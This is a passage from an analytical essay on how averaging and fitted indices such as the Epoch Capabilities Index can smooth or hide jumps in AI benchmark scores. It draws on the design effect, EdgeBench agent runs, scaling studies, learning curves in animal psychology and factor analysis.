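variance of the average = (v/N) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

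N such benchmarks therefore smooth only as well as this number of independent ones:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Survey statisticians call the factor 1 + (N − 1)ρ the design effect. A trial that assigns whole seminar groups to a teaching method needs more students because those in the same group tend to resemble each other, and *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* uses the design effect to calculate how many more.

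For 20 benchmarks with a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so they count as 20/6.7, or about 3, independent benchmarks. In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Lizka (2026) guesses that 20 benchmarks showing the same trend might amount to something like three data points. She gives no correlation, but her guess implies one of about 0.3.

| Benchmarks | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.7 |
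|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 41 | 41 | 8.2 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| No limit | no limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.4 |

Adding correlated benchmarks soon stops helping, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. Suppose that each score typically strays 20 percentage points from its trend over a quarter. Averaging 20 independent benchmarks reduces this to 4.5 points. If their correlation is 0.3, averaging reduces it only to 11.6 points, and adding more benchmarks with the same correlation would never bring it below about 11. If the correlation is 1, all the scores jump together and the average still strays 20 points.

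ρ is hard to estimate because it is the correlation between sudden changes on different benchmarks, whereas the published figures mostly compare levels, meaning whether models that do well on one benchmark also do well on another. The median rank correlation between benchmarks in Epoch AI's data, 0.73, is therefore the wrong number to use for ρ, though it would make 20 benchmarks count as 1.3. A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 on nearly any test, so models spread over several years will show high correlations even if the tests have little else in common, an effect Epoch AI warns about. When *One Capability or Many?* (2026) adjusted scores for release date, the largest shared factor's portion of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty range included no fall.

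Narrowing the range of models gives a better idea of how independent the benchmarks are. Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, calculated the effective dimensionality of several sets of benchmarks, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which models' scores vary. For 12 benchmarks, it was 2.1 across all 295 models but 4.8 across the better-performing half. For a more varied set of 31 benchmarks from Epoch AI's data, it was 7.1.

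These numbers can't be used directly in the argument about averaging, because effective dimensionality is a different measure. If every pair of benchmarks had the same correlation ρ, it would equal N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ²), which is larger than the effective number above because ρ is squared. Solving for ρ gives about 0.65 for the 12 benchmarks across all models and 0.37 across the better half. For the 31 benchmarks, ρ is 0.33, so when averaged they count as about 3 independent benchmarks.

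That is close to Lizka's guess, and it comes from data, though the data measure levels rather than jumps. Some pairs of benchmarks correlate more than others, so the true average correlation is probably somewhat lower than 0.33 and the effective number somewhat higher. A new training method that improves many skills at once could make jumps more correlated than levels, while training a model for one kind of test would make them less correlated. An effective number between 3 and 10 seems plausible for a large composite, but one near 41 does not.

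### What a smooth average rules out

At each release, the composite changes by the weighted sum of the gains on its benchmarks. A smooth composite shows that this sum has always been close to the trend. The individual gains could have been any size, as long as their weighted sum stayed close to the trend.

A smooth composite rules out a large jump shared across skills at any capability level where the composite includes benchmarks of suitable difficulty. It also rules out many single-skill jumps at the same release, unless declines in other skills offset them. Either would move the composite, even if it averaged more benchmarks.

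Scores on any one test can still jump completely, and many tests can do so at different times. A sudden gain in a skill that none of the benchmarks measures would not show up in the scores. Even a jump shared across benchmarks can almost disappear if it happens in a gap between their difficulty levels. In the middle of the 52-point gap left by removing three benchmarks, a jump of 10 ECI points would add about 2 percentage points to the sum of all the scores, compared with 77 if those benchmarks were included.

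Correlation between benchmarks makes the composite a poorer summary of many separate skills, because 41 benchmarks may contain only as much information as a handful of independent ones. But it also makes the composite's smoothness more informative. If benchmarks jumped independently, an average of 41 would look fairly smooth almost regardless of how the models improved. If their jumps are substantially correlated, averaging can't remove the shared part, so a steady rise in the composite is decent evidence that the shared part rose steadily.

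## Where has the smoothing been measured task by task?

Researchers can see averaging smooth out jumps only if they record the individual curves as well as the average. *EdgeBench*, the ByteDance Seed team's study of AI agents on long tasks, provides the fullest such record. Older examples come from studies of language models of different sizes and of animals learning to expect food.

### Five models, 134 tasks

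The tasks range from scientific data analysis and software engineering to formal proofs and games. The team estimates that the average task would take a human expert 57 hours. Five models attempted each task three times, for 12 hours each time: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and two Chinese models, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An agent could submit its work for scoring and learn from the result. The test software also scored the work at fixed intervals without telling the agent, so the record includes progress between submissions.

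The separate tasks produced all sorts of curves. Some rose steadily, while others had long plateaus, sudden breakthroughs or setbacks. When the team averaged all 134 tasks, each model's curve was smooth, and this formula fitted it closely:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

Here S(t) is the average of the best scores reached within t hours of work, S_max is the ceiling it approaches, and t_mid is the time it takes to get halfway there. The exponent β sets how steeply the curve rises. This is the same logistic curve as before, but with the logarithm of working time in place of capability, so each doubling of time is an equal step. R², the share of the variation in scores that the curve accounts for, was at least 0.997 for every model. The fit improved steadily as the team averaged more tasks, from one to all 134.

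A run on one of the tasks shows the kind of uneven progress that the average hides. A GPT-5.5 agent had to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. Its best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 in 12 hours, but only 27 of its 224 submissions raised that score by at least 0.1 points. The largest jump, from 52.3 to 59.7, came between the fourth and fifth hours. The agent had calibrated its model of the two merging objects, which raised the part of the score for their speed and separation from 64 to 89.

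That part makes up 30% of the task's score, so a 25-point jump in it raised the task's score by 7.4 points. That adds only 0.06 points to an average of 134 tasks. The 25-point jump itself came from five separate improvements that the agent made within the hour.

An R² of 0.997 is weak evidence for any particular curve, because one smooth rising curve usually fits another quite well. The team's logistic S-curve typically missed the averaged scores by 0.39 points out of 100, three other S-shaped curves each missed by about 0.40, and a straight line in log time missed by only 0.72. The average clearly rises smoothly, but the exact shape of the rise is not established. The team prefers the logistic curve because of its theory of how agents learn, and acknowledges that the data can't distinguish it from the closest alternative.

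The team also fitted the curve to the first 6.5 hours and used it to predict the rest. The typical error was under one point for every model. This was a fairly easy test, though, because the averages rose by only 2.0 to 4.5 points between hours 6 and 12.

Some of the smoothness comes from counting only the best result so far, which can never fall. It can also rise through luck alone if an agent keeps trying. To check for this, the team ran Opus 4.8 for 12 hours on each of 17 tasks in two ways, as one continuous run and as six fresh starts of two hours each. The continuous runs averaged 43.0, while the best of the fresh starts averaged 36.1, so luck does not explain all the improvement. Records on AI benchmarks also never fall, even when a new model does worse than an old one.

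*Avalon-M1* (2026), a study of AI agents working in teams, reused 49 of the tasks for 784 runs and fitted the same kind of curve to the averages. A single agent finished at 18.5% and a team with four hired agents at 19.8%. Because the study took the formula from the Seed team, it is better seen as a second application than as an independent test.

### Why the average might be an S-curve

*EdgeBench* treats a task as a network of pieces, each worth part of the score. Solved pieces help the agent solve the others, much as getting a program to run makes it possible to find the remaining bugs. If x is the share solved, the agent progresses at a rate of βx(1 − x), because it needs both solved pieces to build on and unsolved pieces to work on. This rate produces a logistic curve. *EdgeBench* uses the logarithm of time, on the assumption that each further level of difficulty multiplies the search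 required.

A task made of a few large pieces will still have plateaus and jumps. For the average of many tasks to approach a single logistic curve, the team's theorem requires the tasks to have similar midpoints and speeds. Help must also flow fairly evenly between the pieces of each task, without bottlenecks, and tasks with large pieces must not make up much of the total score.

An example shows roughly how much the midpoints matter. Suppose β is 1, half the tasks reach their midpoint in half the usual time, and the other half take twice the usual time. Their average stays within about 2 points out of 100 of the S-curve for a task with the usual midpoint. If the two halves instead take a tenth of the usual time and ten times the usual time, the gap reaches about 18 points.

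The average is smooth in both cases. Jumps would remain visible only if a few tasks with large pieces made up much of the score, so a smooth average is easier to get than one that follows the particular formula. A good fit also doesn't confirm that the midpoints are close together, because a wide spread can just lower the fitted β.

### Models of different sizes

AI researchers were averaging scores over many tests well before the current capability indices. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3, the largest of eight models ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). They plotted average accuracy on 42 benchmarks against model size. The average rose steadily, and faster when the prompt included worked examples of the task. Brown and colleagues warned against treating this average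 as a rigorous or meaningful benchmark in itself.

A leap of 50 percentage points on one benchmark would have raised the average by only 1.2. The average could therefore hide such leaps, though Brown and colleagues describe progress on most of the separate tasks as relatively smooth too. GPT-3 also has more than 13 times as many parameters as the next-largest model on the chart, so the scores can't show whether performance rose evenly or suddenly between those two sizes.

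Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, summarise a 2024 study by Owen, which extrapolated overall and single-task scores to models trained with ten times as much computing power. The predicted overall scores for MMLU and for BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, were wrong by up to 20 percentage points. Scores on individual tasks were often unpredictable even when the overall score was roughly predictable.

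Averages were therefore easier to extrapolate, but a 20-point error is too large for many purposes. A model that gets half the questions right could be predicted to get 70% right. According to Shah and colleagues, Gadre and colleagues did much better, predicting a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point with a twentieth of the computing power used to train the model.

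Scores on single tasks sometimes rise dramatically, but Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from chance to above 90% in one step. One was GPT-3's rise on MAWPS, a set of arithmetic word problems, which took more than a tenfold increase in computing power. When so few models cover such a wide range, a gradual rise can look like a jump, which is one reason researchers dispute whether these "emergent" abilities are real. The shortage of models also makes it hard to tell how smooth an average is between the tested sizes.

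### Learning curves in psychology

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did. According to *Slow or sudden*, a review of how animals learn, Krechevsky argued in the 1930s that researchers had to study each animal individually. In 1956 Estes warned that infinitely many different sets of individual curves could produce the same average curve. According to Smith and Ell, he concluded that averages generally can't show what form individual learning takes.

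Experiments in which animals learn that a signal predicts food are an exact example. In the traditional theory, each pairing of the signal with food strengthens the association by a fixed fraction, k, of what the animal has left to learn. After t trials, the strength is 1 − e^(−kt) of its maximum. In 2004, Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam defended a rival theory, in which an animal doesn't respond for a while and then suddenly responds at full strength.

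If every animal that hasn't yet switched has the same chance, k, of switching on the next trial, the share that has switched after t trials is also 1 − e^(−kt). When k is 0.02, the group average after 50 trials is about 63% of the maximum under either theory. Under the first theory, every animal responds at 63% of its full rate, while under the second, 63% of the animals respond fully and the rest not at all.

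Gallistel and his colleagues therefore looked at the records of individual animals and found that learning was more abrupt than the traditional theory predicts. Harris (2011), in *The acquisition of conditioned responding*, tested this on 23 rats over 18 days. Twenty times a day, a light or sound came on for 30 seconds and was followed by a food pellet. Sensors counted how often each rat put its head into the food tray. The group's daily average fitted the traditional curve with an R² of 0.99.

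Harris then fitted each rat's record with a curve flexible enough to describe anything from a gradual rise to a single step. He left out one rat that had largely stopped responding. The other 22 began improving at very different times, reaching 10% of their final rate between trial 3 and trial 113. After that they improved fairly gradually, and a typical rat took 75 trials to go from 10% to 90% of its final rate. Kehoe and colleagues had also found continuous improvement in individual rabbits in 2008, so step-like learning is not a general rule.

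The curves for individual rats had an average R² of only 0.30, because a rat's behaviour varies widely between trials. The daily group average removed most of this variation by combining many rats and 20 trials at a time. Averaging can therefore turn a poor fit into an excellent one even when the individual curves contain no sudden steps. The better fit that the Seed team got from averaging more tasks could likewise come from removing ordinary noise as well as jumps. The evidence for jumps is the plateaus and breakthroughs visible in the separate task curves.

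Harris found that a model of steady learning with a threshold fitted the rats' data about as well as the flexible curve did. In this model, the association grows from the first trial, but the rat doesn't respond until the association reaches the threshold, which works like the floor of a benchmark.

The issue still comes up in research on human memory. When people repeatedly try to recall the same list, their average performance improves gradually. *Revisiting Hebb* points out that each person's learning need not be gradual, even though psychologists have usually inferred from the averages that it is.

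### From separate runs to new AI models

All these averages combine many curves that rise at different times, and each curve has little effect on the average. In the animal experiments and the agent runs, the curves are also largely independent. When the GPT-5.5 agent improved its model of the merging objects, this didn't help it on the other 133 tasks, because each run was separate. Likewise, one rat's discovery doesn't help another rat. Curves for AI benchmarks are less independent, because a new AI model brings everything it has learned in training to every benchmark at once.

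The difference is visible in the 12-hour scores that *EdgeBench* gives for two successive OpenAI models:

| Kind of task | Tasks | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and machine learning | 39 | 33.5 | 44.3 | 10.8 |
| Software engineering | 36 | 54.1 | 65.0 | 10.9 |
| Optimisation | 19 | 27.9 | 33.6 | 5.7 |
| Professional knowledge work | 19 | 38.8 | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Formal mathematics | 13 | 40.8 | 50.0 | 9.2 |
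| Games | 8 | 29.0 | 39.1 | 10.1 |
| All tasks | 134 | 39.3 | 48.4 | 9.1 |

All six kinds of task improved together between these two models, so the average rose by about as much as a typical kind did. During the gravitational-wave run, a jump of similar size on one task, 7.4 points, raised the average by only 0.06 points. Some of the difference between the models may be spurious, because GPT-5.4 had more service interruptions, especially in the later hours, which may have lowered its scores. Such interruptions also affect many tasks at once, so averaging doesn't remove their effect.

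Models don't always differ so evenly. GLM-5.1 scores 37.4 overall, within two points of GPT-5.4, but it is 16 points behind in formal mathematics and nearly 5 points ahead in professional knowledge work. The two models come from different companies, which may have trained them with different priorities. A realistic series of AI releases contains both shared and separate changes, whereas the breakthroughs within separate agent runs are almost never shared.

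How much averaging smooths progress depends heavily on that mixture, because averaging can't remove changes that the tasks share. The agent runs therefore show that averaging can hide jumps in separate tasks, but they can't show how often a new AI model jumps in many skills at once.

The Seed team made one comparison across model generations. It chose 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts scored about equally well, and measured how much each model improved in the next two hours. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, improved about eight times as much as GPT-5-Codex, from September 2025. For the leading models, the fitted trend was a doubling roughly every three months. This is again an average, so a steady trend is compatible with sudden changes in how fast models learn particular tasks.

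The studies of model size are closer to a composite index in this respect, because a larger model also applies all its skills to every test. If the models had suddenly improved at many skills at some size below 13 billion parameters, the 42-benchmark average should have jumped there, but it rose steadily. That is better evidence against jumps shared across skills than anything in the agent runs. But it covers only increases in model size, and successive AI releases also differ in their training data and methods. The ECI's unusually fast rise in late 2024 coincided with one such change in method, the first reasoning models.

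## Is smoothness built into a fitted index?

The arithmetic of averages explains only part of the ECI's behaviour, because the ECI is not an average. Its nearly straight rise could be a discovery about AI or a by-product of the fitting, depending on the assumptions behind the fit.

### What the fit leaves open

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for their 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about seven per model, or a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The fit estimates 253 numbers from these scores: a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark, minus two values fixed to set the scale's zero and unit. The fit doesn't use release dates, so the straight-line trend in capability over time is a finding. Shuffling the dates would leave every fitted capability unchanged, but the points would no longer fall along a line.

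Epoch AI has since rebuilt the method to report uncertainty as well. The current version also gives no preference to evenly spaced capabilities, because before using any scores it treats all capability values within a very wide range as equally likely.

If the scores contained a common jump, the index could show it. Turning the logistic equation round gives the capability that a single score p implies:

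C = D + ln(p/(1 − p))/α

With ARC-AGI's difficulty of 145.4 and slope of 0.21, a score of 26% implies a capability of about 140, and a score of 74% implies about 150. If one release raised the record from 26% to 74%, and scores on other benchmarks rose to match, the index would jump by ten points that day.

Fitting an index smooths out some jumps because it gives each model a single capability score. If nine equally informative benchmark scores imply a capability of 150 and a tenth implies 170, the model gets about 152. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. A fitted index dilutes a jump in a single skill much as an average does, so a smooth index is evidence only against jumps that many benchmarks share.

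### Where the distances come from

The same formula shows how much depends on the assumed curve. On ARC-AGI, a rise from 2% to 26% is worth 13.5 points of capability, while a rise from 26% to 74%, twice as large in percentage points, is worth only 10. This difference follows from ln(p/(1 − p)) rather than from any measurement.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, builds an objection on this by comparing the ECI to IQ. IQ test makers rank people and then space out the ranks to fit a bell curve, so a gain from 85 to 100 equals a gain from 130 to 145 only by convention. In the ECI, the logistic curve sets the spacing.

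Swapping the logistic curve for another S-curve would change little, and Lewis agrees. He mainly objects to the assumption that every benchmark has the same curve, apart from its position and steepness. He sees no reason why chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks should all respond to growing capability in the same way. If each benchmark may have its own rising curve, the scores determine only the order of the models' capabilities, not the distances between them. Anyone can then stretch the capability scale in some places and compress it in others, which can turn a straight line into almost any rising curve.

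To see what the shared curve contributes, suppose that one leading model comes out each year and that a benchmark is neither trivially easy nor impossibly hard for the second and third models. In one scenario, capability grows by 10 points every year, and the benchmark has a difficulty of 115 and a slope of 0.2. In the other, the gain halves each year, and the benchmark has a difficulty of 112.5 and a slope of 0.4.

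| Year | Capability if progress is steady | Expected score | Capability if progress slows | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5% | 100 | 1% |
| 2 | 110 | 27% | 110 | 27% |
| 3 | 120 | 73% | 115 | 73% |
| 4 | 130 | 95% | 117.5 | 88% |

The scores in years 2 and 3 are identical because a steeper benchmark makes up for the smaller gain. If each later benchmark is twice as steep as the one before, the pattern can continue indefinitely.

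The two accounts predict different scores only near the floor and the ceiling. If the actual scores there are 5% and 95%, they fit steady progress better under a logistic curve. But if the benchmark's true curve is lopsided, with a long tail at the bottom and a sharp top, the slowing account also predicts 5%, 27%, 73% and 95%, and we can't tell from the data which account is right.

Yearly gains that halve every year are an extreme slowdown. If they shrank by a tenth each year instead, the two accounts would differ by only about one percentage point at each end, even with logistic curves. Few benchmarks are precise enough to detect that difference, although progress would slow to half its original pace within seven years.

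### Do real benchmarks share a curve?

With enough data, the curve doesn't have to be assumed. Lewis points out that chess ratings once used a curve based on the normal distribution, which predicted fewer upsets than happened, and the logistic curve replaced it. But chess has vast numbers of games, whereas the ECI has perhaps a thousand scores spread over dozens of benchmarks.

In Epoch AI's data from an earlier fit, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 7% on OTIS Mock AIME with an ECI of 130, o1-mini scored 47% with an ECI of about 137, and GPT-5 scored 87% with an ECI of 150. The log-odds rose by 0.36 per ECI point between the first two models, but by only 0.15 between o1-mini and GPT-5. On a logistic curve the rate would be constant, so these three scores suggest a curve that rises quickly and then levels off slowly.

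Two other models both have an ECI of about 138, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended thinking scored 36% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 73%. With this much scatter, it is easy to pick three models that suggest a lopsided curve, but it is also hard to show that the curve is symmetrical.

Newer benchmarks also seem to be steeper. When Lewis reran the ECI's code, benchmarks released since the start of 2024 had slopes about 1.5 times as high, on average, as older ones. The ratio rose to about two when he turned off a penalty that pulls slopes towards zero. This fits the worry that steeper benchmarks are hiding slower progress, but it also fits a harmless explanation, that benchmarks got steeper and the index correctly allowed for it. Alternatively, the slopes of older tests may look low because most models in the data score near those tests' ceilings. Lewis lists these alternatives himself and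 calls the analysis far from conclusive.

### Benchmarks aimed at current models

A test that every model passes or every model fails is of little use, so people write tests a little beyond what the best models can do. This produces the spacing of benchmark difficulties, though nobody plans it. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and unsaturated. Ho and colleagues found that the difficulties of new benchmarks rose over time along with the capabilities of new models.

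Artificial Analysis is also open about wanting its Intelligence Index to separate models. In June, the firm moved two parts of the index to harder task sets that "better separate frontier models" (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The current index uses only the hardest 40 of the 70 problems in the physics test CritPt. The firm also says it may change the formula that converts AA-Briefcase ratings into percentages as models improve, to keep their scores distinct.

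This habit largely explains the even spacing that lets an average rise smoothly. The faster models improve, the sooner their makers' rivals and critics need harder tests.

The fitted index depends less on even spacing because it estimates each benchmark's difficulty. Its estimates for the newest benchmarks are unreliable, though. Ho and colleagues think these estimates are probably too high, because hardly any model has yet scored well enough to show where the steep part of the curve begins.

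The choice of tests can still affect the scale in subtler ways. Lizka suggests that if models fall into clumps of similar capability, people will look for tests that distinguish between models within a clump, and the collection will end up with too many tests at those levels. In a fitted index, the extra tests make estimates at those levels more precise, but they stretch the scale only if their curves also differ in shape from those of other tests.

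Education researchers have tried something similar by linking tests for different school years into one scale. Lewis notes that children's progress seems to speed up or stall as they get older, depending on the method, and that there is little evidence for which is right. Those researchers often have hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils, whereas the ECI treats each benchmark as a single question.

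### What happens when the tests change

The tests in Artificial Analysis's weighted average change quickly. Version 4.0 kept seven older tests, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped one of these, GPQA Diamond, in September because models had saturated it. Version 5 followed in October. By version 5.0.1, only Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench Hard remained of the seven, both in new editions (HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench 4.0).

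Such changes move the scores a lot. When version 4.0 came out, the top score fell from 73 to 50, as VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reported, although no model had got worse. Raschka therefore keeps the version 5.0 scores in his gallery of models separate from the version 4.3.2 ones, and lists a model as "N/A" if it has only an old score.

The blog datamager, which reconstructed four eras of the index from archived pages, found that one change of version lowered scores by about 30% on average and by up to 50% for one model. Reversing a 30% drop requires multiplying the score by 1.43, while reversing a 50% drop requires doubling it. No single factor does both, so anyone joining the versions has to choose how to convert one scale to the other. The blog's own index links successive sets of tests through models that took both, and does not revise past values.

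The ECI avoids this problem because Epoch AI refits the whole index when it adds a benchmark. Artificial Analysis now has a fitted index too, a separate Progress Index that uses item response theory to track progress over time on its *AI Trends* page. The drawback of a continuous scale is that its distances depend on the assumed curve, including the distance between an old test and its replacement.

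### Time horizons and raw scores

METR's time horizon may have these problems too, even though it is measured in minutes, which are real units. Lewis found that the logarithm of the horizon rises almost linearly with the percentage of METR's tasks that a model completes. The horizon doubles about once for every 6 extra percentage points.

There are two reasons for this. METR gives every model the same tasks, so the fitted curve depends almost entirely on the number of successes. Task lengths are also spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling of the horizon brings a similar number of new tasks within reach. At 6 percentage points per doubling, the range from 0 to 100% covers about 17 doublings, enough to get from one second to more than a day. The line bends slightly at around 25%, where the very short tasks give way to longer ones.

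Progress that looks exponential in minutes can therefore look linear in tasks completed. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 has one of 719. In minutes, the upgrade added more than all earlier AI progress combined. It also added 1.3 doublings and 5 points on the ECI, or about four months of progress at the recent pace. Lewis thinks the comparison in minutes is absurd as an account of capability, and most people who have used both models would probably agree.

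Human working time isn't a neutral measure of difficulty either. METR's own engineers completed some tasks from the organisation's codebase about ten times as fast as the people it had hired to set the baseline times. Using faster workers throughout would shorten every horizon but have little effect on the doubling time. Lewis raises a more basic concern, that people may take exponentially longer as tasks get harder for them. If so, a steady gain in ability would produce an exponential rise in the horizon.

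The shared curve can also wrongly lower a model's rating when the model fails less often. Editing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds at every short task it had failed lowers its horizon by about a quarter. A logistic curve is equally steep on both sides of its midpoint, so better results on short tasks make the whole curve steeper, and it then crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

This affects how much weight to give the agreement between the ECI's scale and METR's. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating the two scales using about 60% of the models, kept the rest for validation, and reported an R² of 0.85. The median R² for single benchmarks with enough data was only 0.62. The two scales get their difficulties from different sources, so they need not have agreed this closely. Still, a linear relationship shows only that both scales stretch capability in the same way. If harder tasks are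 steeper in both, they share the distortion, which is how Lewis explains the speed-up that both show in 2024.

### How well the scale survives

Epoch AI says that changes in the slope of the ECI's trend indicate faster or slower progress. It also cautions that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. Lewis accepts the caution but rejects the claim about pace, because stretching the index's scale differently would give a different pace.

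Ho and colleagues refit the index 100 times, dropping a random set of benchmarks each time. The median growth rate was 0.54 units a year, close to the original 0.55, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. Changing the benchmark that anchors the scale made very little difference. These checks show that the trend doesn't depend on a small group of benchmarks, but they don't test the shared curve, because every refit uses it.

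In one check, Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. Although the two shapes are quite different, the line fitted about equally well, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864 for the logistic curve. The fit therefore doesn't depend much on choosing the logistic shape, but we evidently can't tell from the data which shape is right. Like the logistic curve, the line applies one shape to all benchmarks, so whether they share a shape remains open.

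Including the sparse data from before 2023 lowers the growth rate to 0.42 units a year. It also puts the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 at about 0.6 units, and the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 at about 1. Many people had the impression that the first gap was larger, which counts against the idea that equal distances on the scale are equally impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the second gap feel smaller, or that the early estimates are unreliable. On Lewis's view, we should expect this kind of mismatch when a convention sets the distances.

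Lewis has less opposition than the tone of his essay might suggest. One commenter wrote that basically everyone who works on these metrics agrees with him. Another pointed out that even temperature has no obviously correct scale, since a degree near absolute zero is much harder to achieve than a degree at room temperature. A third asked what test could prove him wrong, and suggested refitting the ECI with other common curves, or only with benchmarks older than the model being scored. Lewis expected the 2024 speed-up to still appear in both tests. He said he would learn more if it didn't, because a speed-up that still appeared could come from a distortion common to all the fits.

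He also concedes that some scales are worse than others, and that capability is closer to linear in the ECI than in the ECI raised to the power of 250. One commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* goes further, arguing that if AI progress is linear, the ECI is much more likely than log time horizon to show it as a line. Neither remark establishes that the ECI has equal units. Together they suggest that a doubling of the pace is probably meaningful if it lasts for years and appears when several different curves are fitted, but that a change of 10 or 20% is not, and neither is the straightness of the line in itself.

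### Can a stretch hide a jump?

An order-preserving stretch can hide a change of pace more easily than a jump. It can make a jump look smaller but can't remove it altogether, because a model that was ahead before the stretch is still ahead afterwards.

Suppose that most new leading models gain 3 points of true capability, but one gains 12. That release would look ordinary only if the index compressed those 12 points into 3 while leaving the scale on either side unchanged. Scores on a typical benchmark in the middle of that range would then rise only from 42% to 58% during the jump. Scores on an easier benchmark might rise from 68% to 80%, and on a harder one from 20% to 32%. Each benchmark's curve would have to flatten at exactly the same level of capability, even though the scores at that level differ.

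It is hard to see why tests of chess, law and programming would all become insensitive at the same point, especially since benchmark makers don't know where a future model will jump. A gradual slowdown could stay hidden without such a coincidence if benchmarks slowly become steeper as they get harder, and Lewis's figures suggest that they may have done so. The shared curve therefore seriously weakens claims about the pace of progress, but only slightly weakens the case against large common jumps.

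Such a jump could still fail to show up in a fitted index in a few cases. One is when it falls in a gap between the benchmarks' difficulties, as can also happen with an average, although Epoch AI's requirement of four scores between 10% and 90% removes the worst cases.

A large practical gain can also produce a very small change in score. An autopilot that is right 99.9% of the time is far more useful than one that is right 99% of the time. On a benchmark with no faulty questions and a slope of 0.21, that improvement would equal 11 ECI points, the same as going from 24% to 76%. On a real benchmark, a few faulty questions would hide the improvement completely.

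Finally, a jump may not appear in the data because of how people release their work. *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*, an essay by Greenblatt, gives the example of batch normalisation, a major advance in training neural networks. In the paper that introduced it, the method lowered the record error on the image-recognition test ImageNet only from 4.94% to 4.82%, probably because the researchers stopped improving their system once they had beaten the record. An AI company could similarly split a large advance into several modest releases. The index would then correctly show smooth progress across the released models, even though the advance behind them was sudden.

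## Does a smooth composite show that there is one underlying capability?

Epoch AI designed the ECI to give each model a single capability score. AI models might have one general ability that determines how well they do at everything, or they might have many separate skills that improve together. Researchers have mostly investigated this by using two old statistical techniques to study how scores vary between models.

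Principal component analysis starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. After rescaling the columns so that all of them vary equally, it finds the weighted sum of columns that differs most between models. If the benchmarks have nothing to do with each other, no weighted sum does much better than a single column. If good models are good at everything, something close to a plain total captures most of the differences. When every pair of K benchmarks has the same correlation r, this first component's share of the total variation is

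share = [1 + (K − 1)r] / K

For five benchmarks with a pairwise correlation of 0.71, the first principal component explains 77% of the variance. This share equals 1 divided by the effective number of independent benchmarks, so the same correlation makes one component dominate and stops an average from smoothing out jumps.

Factor analysis is similar, but it splits each score into a part shared with other benchmarks and a part specific to that benchmark, which includes noise. It models only the shared part, and the percentages reported are often percentages of that shared variation. The general factor is the single dimension that accounts for most of the shared variation. Researchers using either technique usually compare the result with one from a table of the same size filled with random numbers, because even unrelated columns correlate slightly by chance.

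### A dominant factor in almost every dataset

Krakauer's table covers 39 models and 14 benchmarks, but more than half of its entries are empty. His main result comes from 19 models with scores on all five benchmarks for which he fitted growth curves. One component accounts for 90% of the variation in these scores, and the next for 7%.

*One Capability or Many?* uses a July 2026 snapshot of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard. Across the 96 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) with scores on all 12 benchmarks, the first component accounts for 79% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation across 156 models and 10 benchmarks, but its scores also come from Artificial Analysis, so the two results are not fully independent.

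Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) used by far the largest sample, 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The largest factor accounted for 72% of the common variation across 19 BBH tasks. The share was lower in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, at about half of all variation. That analysis covered a wider mix of benchmarks and filled in missing scores using those of similar models.

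A test's label also matters less than one might expect. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. A reasoning test and a knowledge test often ranked the models about as similarly as two reasoning tests did. But safety benchmarks often correlated weakly with each other, even when they supposedly measured the same thing. A dominant factor is therefore common among capability tests, but not every set of language model tests produces one.

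Some dominance by a single factor is almost guaranteed, though. Whenever all the correlations between tests are positive, there will be a general factor that correlates positively with every test. *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), an essay on human intelligence testing, shows that this factor can be large even without a common cause. In a thousand sets of random positive correlations between five imaginary tests, a single factor accounted for 47% of the variation on average. The figure is typically 40 to 60% in human intelligence tests, according to Krakauer. The AI figures are mostly well above both, but IQ scores compare people with others of their own age, whereas Krakauer's 19 models span more than a year of very fast improvement.

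### Two unrelated skills that improve together

Imagine an AI industry in which skill at chess and skill at translation have nothing to do with each other. Four models come out each year. The average score on both tests is 20 in the first year and rises by 20 points a year. Each model is 10 points above or below the year's average on each test, and every combination occurs once. The table gives the chess score and then the translation score:

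| Year | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 10 | 10, 30 | 30, 10 | 30, 30 |
| 2 | 30, 30 | 30, 50 | 50, 30 | 50, 50 |
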